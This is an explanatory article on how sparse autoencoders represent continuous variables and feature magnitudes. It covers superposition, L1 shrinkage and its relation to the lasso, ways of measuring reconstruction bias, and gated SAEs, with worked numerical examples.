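# How sparse autoencoders handle continuous variables and feature magnitudes

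## What a sparse autoencoder does, and two ways a quantity can vary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal states of a larger one. It takes a list of numbers from inside the larger network and rebuilds it as a sum of a few learned directions, each multiplied by a non-negative strength. Researchers use SAEs in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, because many of the learned directions correspond to things a person can name. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and found directions for Arabic script, base64-encoded strings and mathematical prose.

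Many of the properties a network deals with vary by degree, such as temperature, the year a text is about, and a word's position in a line. The strengths in an SAE's sums are a natural place to look for these values, but whether we can read them there depends on how the network stores the quantity and how the SAE's training affects the strengths.

### Features as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Image models have one such vector for each patch of the image. Individual entries in these vectors are often hard to interpret. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

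Directions, meaning weighted combinations of many entries, tend to be easier to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the linear form of this idea. Each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and when several features are present with values $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. A feature can be a complicated function of the text, since only the step from the features' values to the activation vector has to be linear.

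The term "feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the last one in mind but did not commit to it. For the study of SAEs, the essential point is that a feature is a property the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it.

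### More features than dimensions

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. This causes interference, because a feature that is present also shows up faintly along every direction that overlaps its own. If most features are absent most of the time, there is little interference.

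*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three unit-length directions, one per feature, lie in a plane 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. If one feature is present with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and keeps the correct one for any positive $t$. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without loss if only one is present at a time. But if all three are present with equal strength, they sum to the zero vector, the same result as when no feature is present.

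Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five as a pentagon.

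These are toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. The evidence from language models is less direct. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Gurnee and colleagues in which three neurons together identified one compound word almost perfectly, though each also responded to unrelated phrases. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the study did not try to show that there are more features than neurons.

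### The standard sparse autoencoder

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a large unknown set, it should be possible to find those directions given enough examples. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and they have stronger methods for it than SAEs. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because a stronger iterative method might extract features that the network cannot use, while an SAE does roughly what one of the network's own layers could do.

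Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard design as two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a list of strengths $f$, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

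Each entry of $f$, called a latent activation, belongs to one latent, the SAE's basic unit. The ReLU ensures that these activations are never negative. A latent has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and a bias, which determine when it fires and how strongly, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. The researcher chooses the width, which is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors.

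Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction, and the second is the L1 penalty. Latent activations are never negative, so their L1 norm is their sum, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that sum relative to the reconstruction error.

Researchers want to minimize L0, the number of latents active on an input, usually averaged over a dataset. L0 changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and they penalize the L1 norm instead. Unlike L0, the L1 penalty grows with how strongly each latent fires, so it makes latent activations too small, an effect called shrinkage.

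### A worked example

Take a two-dimensional activation vector $x = (2.2,\ 1.6)$ and an SAE with three latents, with all biases at zero.

| Latent | Encoder row | Latent activation on $x$ | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,\ -0.75)$ | $2.2 - 1.2 = 1$ | $(1,\ 0)$ |
| 2 | $(0,\ 1.25)$ | $2$ | $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ |
| 3 | $(0,\ -1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1.6) = 0$ | $(0,\ -1)$ |

The reconstruction is $1\cdot(1, 0) + 2\cdot(0.6, 0.8) = (2.2,\ 1.6)$, which is exact. Two latents are active, so L0 is 2. The L1 norm is 3, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.3.

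The encoder row of latent 1 differs from its decoder direction because it corrects for interference from latent 2. The two latents' decoder directions overlap, so a plain dot product of $x$ with $(1, 0)$ gives 2.2, of which 1.2 comes from latent 2. The $-0.75$ in the encoder row subtracts that 1.2.

All three decoder directions have length 1, because if training could change their lengths freely, it could lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity. For example, halving every latent activation and doubling every decoder direction leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged, but reduces the penalty from 0.3 to 0.15. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, like Bricken and colleagues before them, therefore hold each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at unit length during training. This also gives latent activations a fixed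 scale, so an activation of 2 means that the latent contributes a vector of length 2.

### Intensity and position

Suppose latents 1 and 2 in the example match two features of the network. If feature 1 doubles in strength, the activation vector becomes $(3.2,\ 1.6)$, and latent 1 goes from 1 to 2 while latent 2 doesn't change. This is variation in intensity, where length along one direction represents how much of one thing is present. According to *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, researchers at first hoped that all SAE directions would work like this, with one concept per direction and the magnitude representing something like intensity or confidence.

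Other quantities, such as the day of the week, vary in *which* value they take rather than *how much* of something there is. Each value is a position on some curve or surface, and for a variable that repeats, the natural curve is a circle.

Imagine the seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle of radius $r$, so that a day at angle $\theta$ has the activation vector $r(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$. The length of the vector is $r$ for every day and carries no information about which day it is. The length along one fixed direction does a little better. For a direction at angle $\varphi$ it is

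$$r\cos(\theta - \varphi).$$

If the direction points at Monday and $r = 1$, the reading is 1.00 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, $-0.22$ for Wednesday and Saturday, and $-0.90$ for Thursday and Friday. A latent with this direction and no bias therefore gives the same output for Tuesday and Sunday, and outputs zero for the four days with negative readings. The reading also scales with the radius, so a Tuesday with $r = 1.6$ gives 1.00, the same as a Monday with $r = 1$. Readings along two perpendicular directions would determine both the day and the radius, but one latent activation is a single number. In practice, SAEs often cover such a curve with many latents that each fire on a short stretch of it, which is called tiling.

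One direction is enough to read a position along a straight line, but curves cause difficulty. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites earlier work by Yedidia, which found that the position vectors of GPT-2, an early language model, trace a helix. These vectors encode where a token is in the text. A helix combines the two cases because it advances in a straight line along its axis but forms a circle when viewed from the end.

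A variable can also have both intensity and position. In the weekday picture, the angle could stand for the day and the radius for how strongly the passage concerns a weekday. Something similar occurs in real networks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Diego-Simón and colleagues in which polar coordinates, a distance and an angle, jointly encode whether two words are grammatically related and which type of relation they have.

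These shapes are examples of feature manifolds, the curves or surfaces that activation vectors trace as a continuous variable changes. Bhalla and colleagues write an activation vector as a sum of a few points, each from a different manifold. The older picture is a sum of a few directions, each with its own strength. It is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin, because choosing a point on a ray amounts to choosing a strength.

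To look for such shapes, they filled sentence templates with different weekdays, temperatures, ages and colours and plotted the activation vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The days formed a loop. The colours formed a bowl-like surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as a further dimension. When they gradually moved an activation vector from the centre of the Wednesday cluster to that of the Thursday cluster, the model's output probabilities also shifted smoothly, so the shape has some bearing on what the model does. They use the word "manifold" cautiously, describing it as partly convention and partly hope.

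The circles may have another explanation. Shi and colleagues point to work by Prieto and colleagues, who obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a small space. A loop on a plot could therefore come from either one circular variable or a dozen separate features arranged in a ring.

### Latents and features

A latent is a unit of the SAE, and a feature is a property that the network represents. The literature often uses "feature" for both. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use it only for the learned units, expressly to avoid defining the represented properties. Shi and colleagues call the units "latents" because the method is supposed to establish that they match features.

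The loss does not guarantee that latents match the network's features. If the network adds two features in the worked example, with strengths 1 and 2, a single latent pointing straight at $x$ would also rebuild it exactly. Its activation would be the length of $x$, about 2.72, so the loss would be 0.272 instead of 0.3. If inputs with that mixture are common, an SAE with a spare latent lowers its loss by giving the mixture its own latent, even though the network has no separate feature for it.

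Shi and colleagues report a more striking case from Makelov and colleagues, who generated data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the true number of features was two. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower sum of error and penalty than the best dictionary of two, at every penalty weight up to about 7. Splitting can therefore lower this sum even when there are no finer features to find. For the same reason, a dictionary's width doesn't measure the number of features. One dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fire, and neither figure is an estimate of how many features the model has.

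Splitting can also follow real distinctions. When Bricken and colleagues widened their dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096, one latent for base64 strings was replaced by three. One preferred letters and another digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it fired on strings that decode to ordinary text. They also compared SAEs from two separately trained copies of the language model. The median correlation between a latent and its closest counterpart in the other copy was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the networks' own neurons. They took this as a sign that the units have some existence beyond one model, but granted that a consistent quirk of dictionary learning could also produce agreement. They stayed agnostic on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of such units or whether the units are a convenient description after the fact.

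The same doubt about whether a pattern comes from the network or from the SAE's training objective takes two forms for continuous quantities. A latent's activation may rise steadily with temperature because the network stores temperature as the length of a vector, but the sparsity penalty also affects the size of the activation. Another latent may fire only on the 1990s because the network represents that decade as a unit, or because splitting up the years lowered the SAE's loss and one of the pieces happened to be the 1990s. A partial test is to keep the network fixed and change the SAE. If a property of the latents changes with the penalty, the encoder or the width, it does not depend on the network alone.

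## The L1 penalty: why latent activations come out too small

The L1 penalty grows with the latent activations, so training can lower an SAE's loss by shrinking each activation slightly, without changing which latents are active.

### Shrinkage in a single latent

Suppose a network stores one feature with strength $g$ along a direction of length 1, and an SAE has one latent whose decoder direction matches it exactly. If the latent activation is $a$, the squared error is $(a-g)^2$ and the loss is

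$$(a-g)^2 + \lambda a.$$

The slope of this expression in $a$ is $2(a-g) + \lambda$, which is zero at $a = g - \lambda/2$. Latent activations can't be negative, so a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ gets an activation of zero:

$$a = \max(g - \lambda/2,\ 0).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of $\tfrac12$. A smaller positive $\lambda$ reduces this shrinkage but doesn't remove it. If $a$ drops from the correct value $g$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the error rises by $\varepsilon^2$ and the penalty falls by $\lambda\varepsilon$, so the total loss falls whenever $\varepsilon < \lambda$.

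An SAE's encoder can do this subtraction exactly. If a latent's encoder row equals the feature's direction and its bias is $-\lambda/2$, the latent outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(g - \lambda/2)$. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013), which predates the use of SAEs on language models, also observes that a ReLU with an encoder bias is a shrinkage function for positive numbers.

Some SAE losses average the squared error over the $d$ dimensions of the activation vector. With a penalty weight of $c$, the loss is $(a-g)^2/d + ca$. Multiplying by $d$ gives the earlier expression with $\lambda = cd$, so the subtraction is $cd/2$. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey, who derived this formula in 2024, trained SAEs with $c = 0.002$ on vectors of 512 dimensions. Even this small weight gives a subtraction of 0.512.

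| True strength | Latent activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.488 | 51% |
| 2 | 1.488 | 26% |
| 10 | 9.488 | 5% |

Every feature above the cutoff loses the same amount, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. Two features with strengths in the ratio 10:1 end up with latent activations in a ratio of about 19:1.

This idealisation assumes that the latent has the right direction and that nothing else is present, but reconstructing a real activation vector usually takes dozens of latents with overlapping directions.

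### The Lasso

Statisticians knew this effect long before SAEs. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Robert Tibshirani (1996) proposed the lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), which fits a linear regression under a limit on the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. An SAE with a fixed dictionary faces nearly the same problem on each input. The activation vector is the data to fit, the decoder directions are the predictors, and the latent activations are the coefficients. The main differences are that latent activations can't be negative and that the encoder estimates them in one pass instead of solving for them.

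When the predictors are orthogonal, the Lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. Tibshirani compares this with ridge regression and best subset selection, which are both older. Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients, which multiplies them all by the same factor and so never sets any to exactly zero. Best subset selection keeps the largest coefficients at their full values and drops the rest. This is closest to what SAE researchers want, but an exact search over subsets is impractical for large dictionaries.

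In Tibshirani's data on prostate cancer, the Lasso and best subset selection kept the same three of eight predictors. The coefficients from subset selection, however, tended to be larger than those from a regression on all eight, while the Lasso's were smaller.

Tibshirani saw shrinkage as partly an advantage. Ordinary regression coefficients can vary a lot from one sample to the next, and shrinking them adds some bias but reduces this variance, which can improve predictions. However, someone who reads a latent activation as the strength of a feature cares about the coefficient itself, so the bias is a problem for them.

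The regression literature also covers overlapping directions. Ryan Tibshirani, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, a set of lecture notes, gives the general solution. Let $G$ be the matrix of dot products between the decoder directions of the active latents, and let $a^{*}$ be the activations that would minimise the error alone. As long as the same latents stay active, the penalised solution is

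$$a = a^{*} - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,G^{-1}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If the directions are at right angles, $G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ is also a column of ones and every latent loses $\lambda/2$.

In the worked example of the previous section, two active latents had activations of 1 and 2 and directions with a dot product of 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives activations of 0.969 and 1.969. Each activation shrinks by 0.031 instead of 0.05. The loss falls from 0.3 to 0.297, so the exact reconstruction in that example did not minimize the loss.

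With three latents, the penalty can increase one of the activations. Suppose latent A's direction has a dot product of 0.6 with both B's and C's, which are at right angles to each other. With the same $\lambda$, B and C each lose 0.071 and A gains 0.036, because A can replace part of both at a lower total penalty. The lecture notes prove that the sum of the absolute coefficients always falls, so "shrinkage" is accurate for the total but not necessarily for each latent.

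### Wright and Sharkey's experiment

Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey with drawing attention to shrinkage in SAEs, which Wright and Sharkey called feature suppression. They studied Pythia-70m, a small open language model with six layers, and trained one SAE per layer on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Each SAE had 2,048 latents for 512 dimensions and was trained on six passes through 100 million tokens of web text.

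On average, a reconstruction was between 84% and 89% as long as the original vector in the first five layers and 99.5% as long in the sixth.

To see how much of this they could repair, they inserted a scaling factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder. They then continued training on the squared error without the sparsity penalty, varying which parameters could change. They also put the reconstructions back into the language model and measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token. The last column below is the share of the SAE's added perplexity that each method removed. Both columns are averages over the six layers.

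| Parameters trained | Reduction in squared error | Added perplexity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE and loss, trained for longer | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scaling factors only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scaling factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scaling factors and whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The methods that train only scaling factors and decoder parameters don't change the encoder, so the same latents fire. Even training the whole decoder barely changed its directions. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.983, where 1 means no change, so the improvement came largely from changing how much each latent contributes. In layer 1, training the decoder reduced the model's perplexity from 93.8 to 78.8 with the same average of 13.3 active latents per token.

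Wright and Sharkey also tried three variants that trained parts of the encoder, and in all of them far more latents fired. One variant changed only the scaling factors and the encoder biases, which suggests that the biases are responsible. In a standard SAE, a latent's bias determines both how much the encoder subtracts from the feature's strength and how strong the input must be for the latent to fire. A higher bias restores the lost strength, but it also lets through weak interference from other features. Without the L1 penalty, the loss no longer penalizes these extra firings, so training keeps any that reduce the error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated encoder separates the two functions of the bias.

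A reduction of only 6% in squared error suggests that most of an SAE's error has causes other than shrinkage, although a scaling factor measures shrinkage imperfectly. If the encoder subtracts a constant, the correct repair is to add that constant back to every active latent. Multiplication can only do this for a latent that always fires at about the same strength. If a latent fires at both 0.488 and 9.488, no single factor can correct those values to 1 and 10.

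Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a more flexible repair, in which they froze a trained SAE and learned a scaling factor and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved the SAE only a little, probably because the L1 penalty also affects which directions an SAE learns, and adjusting the activations afterwards can't correct those. Rescaling is still sometimes used because it takes little compute. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) cites the $cd/2$ formula and describes a rescaling procedure that freezes the encoder and retrains the decoder and scaling factors.

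### Frequency and regression dilution

The one-latent calculation predicts that weak latents need larger scaling factors than strong ones, since the penalty removes a larger share of their activation. It also predicts that how often a feature occurs does not affect its scaling factor. If the feature is present on a fraction $p$ of inputs, then $p$ multiplies both the error and the penalty, so the best activation stays the same.

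Wright and Sharkey checked both predictions in layer 5, using the version that trained the whole decoder. As predicted, a latent's scaling factor correlated negatively with the logarithm of its average strength ($-0.71$). But it also correlated positively with the logarithm of its frequency ($0.79$), where they had expected no correlation. The correlation with frequency remained when they controlled for strength (a partial correlation of 0.65).

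If the encoder subtracts a constant, the amount that fine-tuning adds to each latent's average activation should be unrelated to the latent's strength. They found a plain correlation close to zero, at $-0.08$, but it rose to 0.38 after they controlled for frequency. Constant subtraction is therefore only a rough description of what happens in a real SAE.

Wright and Sharkey discussed regression dilution as one way frequency could matter. When the input to a linear regression contains noise, the fitted coefficient comes out too small, with or without a penalty. In an SAE, the noise is interference from other features, which sometimes makes a latent fire when its own feature is absent.

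For example, suppose a latent fires at 2 on 100 inputs where its feature is present with strength 2. Interference also makes it fire at 1 on 100 inputs where the feature is absent. The scaling factor $s$ that minimises the squared error is

$$s = \frac{100 \cdot 2 \cdot 2}{100 \cdot 2^2 + 100 \cdot 1^2} = 0.8,$$

so the feature's true strength of 2 becomes 1.6. If the feature is present on only 10 inputs and the false firings stay the same, the best factor drops to 0.29. If it is present on 1,000, the factor is 0.98. Rare features suffer most because false firings make up a larger share of their latents' activity.

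Wright and Sharkey argued that retraining the decoder could not repair dilution, because dilution starts in the encoder. They still expected no relationship between frequency and the scaling factors. The example suggests instead that dilution should make the scaling factors smaller for rare latents, since a scaling factor is itself a regression coefficient fitted to noisy latent activations. They found a correlation in that direction, but dilution is only a possible explanation because they didn't measure how much of each latent's activity was interference.

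A low latent activation is not enough to show that the L1 penalty is responsible. Noise in the encoder can also lower activations, and removing the penalty would not remove the noise.

### Measuring shrinkage

The ratio of lengths that Wright and Sharkey used has a different problem. It overstates shrinkage because an SAE leaves out whatever part of the activation vector its latents can't represent, which makes the reconstruction shorter even if every latent activation is correct.

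Suppose the average squared length of the activation vectors is 100 and the average squared error is 20. If the reconstructions have no tendency to be too long or too short, the error is on average at right angles to them. By Pythagoras, their average squared length is $100 - 20 = 80$, so the ratio of lengths is $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$. Wright and Sharkey measured about the same ratio in layer 1, although this example has no shrinkage.

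Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that avoids the problem, the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$. It is the number by which one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to make the squared error as small as possible:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \hat{x}/\gamma' - x \right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Solving this gives a formula that contains only average squared lengths and the average squared error:

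$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]} = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means that no overall rescaling would reduce the error, and a value below 1 indicates shrinkage. In the example, $\gamma = 160/(80 + 100 - 20) = 1$, as it should be. If we shorten every reconstruction by 10%, the average squared length falls to 64.8 and the error rises to 20.8. The formula then gives $129.6/144 = 0.9$, while the ratio of lengths drops to 0.80.

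We can roughly estimate the overstatement from Wright and Sharkey's results. After they retrained the decoder without a penalty, $\gamma$ should have been very close to 1, because otherwise training could have reduced the error further by rescaling everything. Yet the ratio of lengths was still below 1 in the first five layers.

| Layer | Ratio before | Ratio after retraining the decoder |
|---|---|---|
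| 1 | 0.887 | 0.977 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.931 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.929 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 1.001 |

About a fifth of the original shortfall remained in layer 1, and more than half remained in layers 4 and 5. Wright and Sharkey suggested that features missing from the encoder might explain the remainder, which fits the argument from Pythagoras. Shrinkage did occur in Pythia-70m, but in the later of these layers it was perhaps half as large as one would infer from the ratios.

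Rajamanoharan and colleagues report $\gamma$ for many standard SAEs. The values below are for the attention output of layer 20 in Gemma-7B, an open language model from Google. These SAEs all have 196,608 latents and the same learning rate, and differ only in penalty weight.

| Penalty weight | L0 | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 10.8 | 0.715 |
| 0.00005 | 25.1 | 0.786 |
| 0.00003 | 50.3 | 0.841 |
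| 0.00002 | 97.3 | 0.878 |
| 0.000015 | 148.6 | 0.867 |
| 0.00001 | 329.7 | 0.895 |

The language model is the same in every row of the table, so it alone can't explain the differences. SAEs with a stronger penalty underestimate more, with one small exception. Even an SAE that uses 330 latents per token produces reconstructions that are about 10% too short.

The amount of shrinkage also depends on where the activation vectors come from. Most standard SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, a larger relative of Pythia-70m, have values between 0.92 and 0.99. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports about 0.98 for SAEs on a chess-playing model and about 0.80 for SAEs on an Othello-playing model, and suggests that the models or the data might explain the gap. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) re-optimised the activations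 of L1-trained SAEs after training and also found that they had been too low.

Some values of $\gamma$ are hard to interpret. One SAE on Gemma-7B's residual stream has a $\gamma$ of 2.18, which means its reconstructions are more than twice as long as they should be, and an L1 penalty can't explain that. This SAE's training probably went wrong, since SAEs with slightly higher and lower penalty weights have values close to 1, and fewer than 10% of its latents ever fired.

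A more general limitation is that $\gamma$ is one number for a whole SAE, and long vectors dominate it because the formula squares lengths. Suppose half the inputs contain a feature of strength 1, the other half contain a feature of strength 10, and the encoder subtracts 0.512 from both. Then $\gamma$ is 0.95, which looks mild even though the weak feature has lost more than half its strength. Dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ brings the strong feature back to about 10 but the weak one only to 0.52.

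### Ranking, thresholds and comparisons

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, warns that shrinkage affects any use of an SAE that ranks features by magnitude, sets thresholds on magnitude or compares magnitudes across inputs. The effect depends on whether every latent shrinks by the same amount. The examples below use Wright and Sharkey's 0.512.

Subtracting the same amount from two latents can't reverse their order on a single input, although it can make both zero. It can, however, reverse the order of their averages over a dataset. Suppose one feature is present on 20% of tokens with strength 1, and another on 1.5% of tokens with strength 10. Their true averages are 0.20 and 0.15. If each latent activation is too small by 0.51, the averages become 0.098 and 0.142. A researcher who sorts latents by average activation would then favour rare, strong features over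 common, weak ones.

Unequal losses can reverse the order of two latents' activations on a single input too. In the three-latent case above, B and C each lost 0.071 and A gained 0.036, so if the true strengths of A and B are 1.95 and 2.00, their activations are about 1.99 and 1.93.

The subtraction shifts any threshold set on a latent's activation by the same amount. A rule that flags inputs where the latent exceeds 1 will only flag those where the feature's true strength is above 1.512. An activation of zero can mean that the feature is absent or that it is weaker than 0.512. Because the subtraction depends on the penalty weight, a threshold chosen for one SAE doesn't carry over to one trained on the same layer with a different weight.

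When we compare one latent across inputs, differences are more reliable than ratios. If a feature's strength rises from 2 to 10, the latent activation rises from 1.488 to 9.488, and the difference of 8 is correct. But if the strength doubles from 1 to 2, the activation roughly triples, from 0.488 to 1.488. For a variable that the network stores as intensity, such a latent follows changes once the feature's strength exceeds about 0.5. Below that the activation is zero, so the latent can be inactive even when the feature is weakly present.

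The penalty also changes position if position depends on more than one latent. For example, suppose two latents with perpendicular directions together represent a point on a circle. If their true strengths are 4 and 1, the point lies at an angle of 14°. After the subtraction, they are 3.488 and 0.488, and the angle is 8°. The weaker activation loses a larger share of its value, so the point moves towards the direction of the stronger latent. A correction based on $\gamma$ would divide both activations by the same number, which changes the radius but leaves the angle at 8°.

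## Gated sparse autoencoders: detecting and measuring separately

An SAE's encoder selects which latents are active on an input and estimates how strong each active one should be. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued in 2024 that only the selection needs the L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active latents low, and that penalising the strength estimates just causes shrinkage. Their gated SAE splits the encoder into two paths, one for each task, and penalises only the path that selects latents.

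### Why one bias is not enough

They illustrate the conflict between detecting a feature and measuring it with a made-up feature present on half of all inputs. When the feature is present, readings along the latent's encoder direction have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, interference from other features produces readings with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

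A ReLU latent with a bias of zero measures the feature correctly but also fires on half of the inputs where the feature is absent. A bias of $-1$ cuts these false firings to about 16% of such inputs and misses only about 2% of real occurrences. However, it also subtracts 1 from every remaining activation, so a reading of 2 becomes 1.

Doubling the output corrects this value but not the others. A reading of 1.5 becomes 1, and a reading of 3 becomes 4. Every difference in strength also comes out twice as large, which is a problem if the latent is supposed to track a quantity that varies by degree. A better latent would fire only when the reading is above 1, but would then output the full reading.

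Rajamanoharan and colleagues never tested this toy model against real data. They say it is an open question how many features are continuous in this way. They guess that most are essentially yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text is about basketball, and that a feature's strength represents the model's confidence.

### The gate and the magnitude

Let $p_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}})$ be the reading along the encoder row of latent $i$. The gated encoder uses this reading twice:

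$$\tilde f_i(x) = \mathbb{1}\left[\,p_i + b_{\text{gate},i} > 0\,\right]\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e^{r_{\text{mag},i}}\, p_i + b_{\text{mag},i}\right)$$

The first factor is the gate, a step function equal to 1 if the expression in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The second factor is the magnitude, which rescales the reading and adds its own bias. The exponential keeps the scaling factor positive. The decoder is the same as in a standard SAE.

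Two separate encoders would increase the number of parameters by 50%. Because the two paths share the row $w_i$, each latent has only two more parameters than a standard one: the scaling parameter $r_{\text{mag},i}$ and a second bias.

Sharing the row also makes the encoder equivalent to a single path with a threshold. If we multiply both sides of the gate's condition by $e^{r_{\text{mag}}}$ and add $b_{\text{mag}}$, it becomes

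$$e^{r_{\text{mag}}}\,p + b_{\text{mag}} > \theta, \qquad \theta = b_{\text{mag}} - e^{r_{\text{mag}}}\, b_{\text{gate}}.$$

The latent therefore outputs its magnitude if that exceeds $\theta$, and zero otherwise. For example, if the scaling factor is 1.2, the gate bias is $-0.5$ and the magnitude bias is 0.1, then $\theta = 0.1 + 1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. A reading of 0.4 gives a magnitude of 0.58, so the gate stays closed and the latent outputs zero. A reading of 0.6 gives a magnitude of 0.82, so the gate opens and the latent outputs 0.82. This latent never outputs a value between 0 and 0.7. A ReLU with such a jump is called a JumpReLU.

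### Training the gate

Gradient descent can't train the gates with the most obvious loss, the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the gates. Each gate is 0 or 1, so their sum is L0, which has no useful gradient. For example, if the expression inside a gate drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the gate stays at 1 and the loss doesn't change.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by also using the values inside the gates before the step. Write $\pi_i = p_i + b_{\text{gate},i}$ for these gate values. The loss has three terms:

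$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}(\tilde f(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x)) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x))) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the error of the SAE's actual output. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate values, which does have a gradient. On its own, this penalty would close every gate. The third term, the auxiliary loss, prevents this by penalizing the error when the decoder reconstructs the activation vector using the gate values as latent activations.

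The last two terms together are the loss of a standard SAE. A gated SAE therefore trains a standard encoder, which still shrinks activations, but uses it only to decide which latents fire.

In the one-latent case from the previous section, with $\lambda = 1$, the sum of the last two terms is smallest when the gate value is the feature's strength minus 0.5. The first term has no penalty, so whenever the gate is open, the best output is the feature's full strength.

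| Feature's strength | Gate value | Standard latent | Gated latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $-0.1$ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

The gate removes the bias in measured strengths, so ratios between active values are now correct. Weak features are no easier to detect, though, because the cutoff hasn't moved. A feature of strength 0.4 still produces no output, and a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the latent jump from 0 to 0.6.

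### Why the auxiliary decoder is frozen

The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gates without changing the decoder directions, which the shrunken gate values would otherwise distort.

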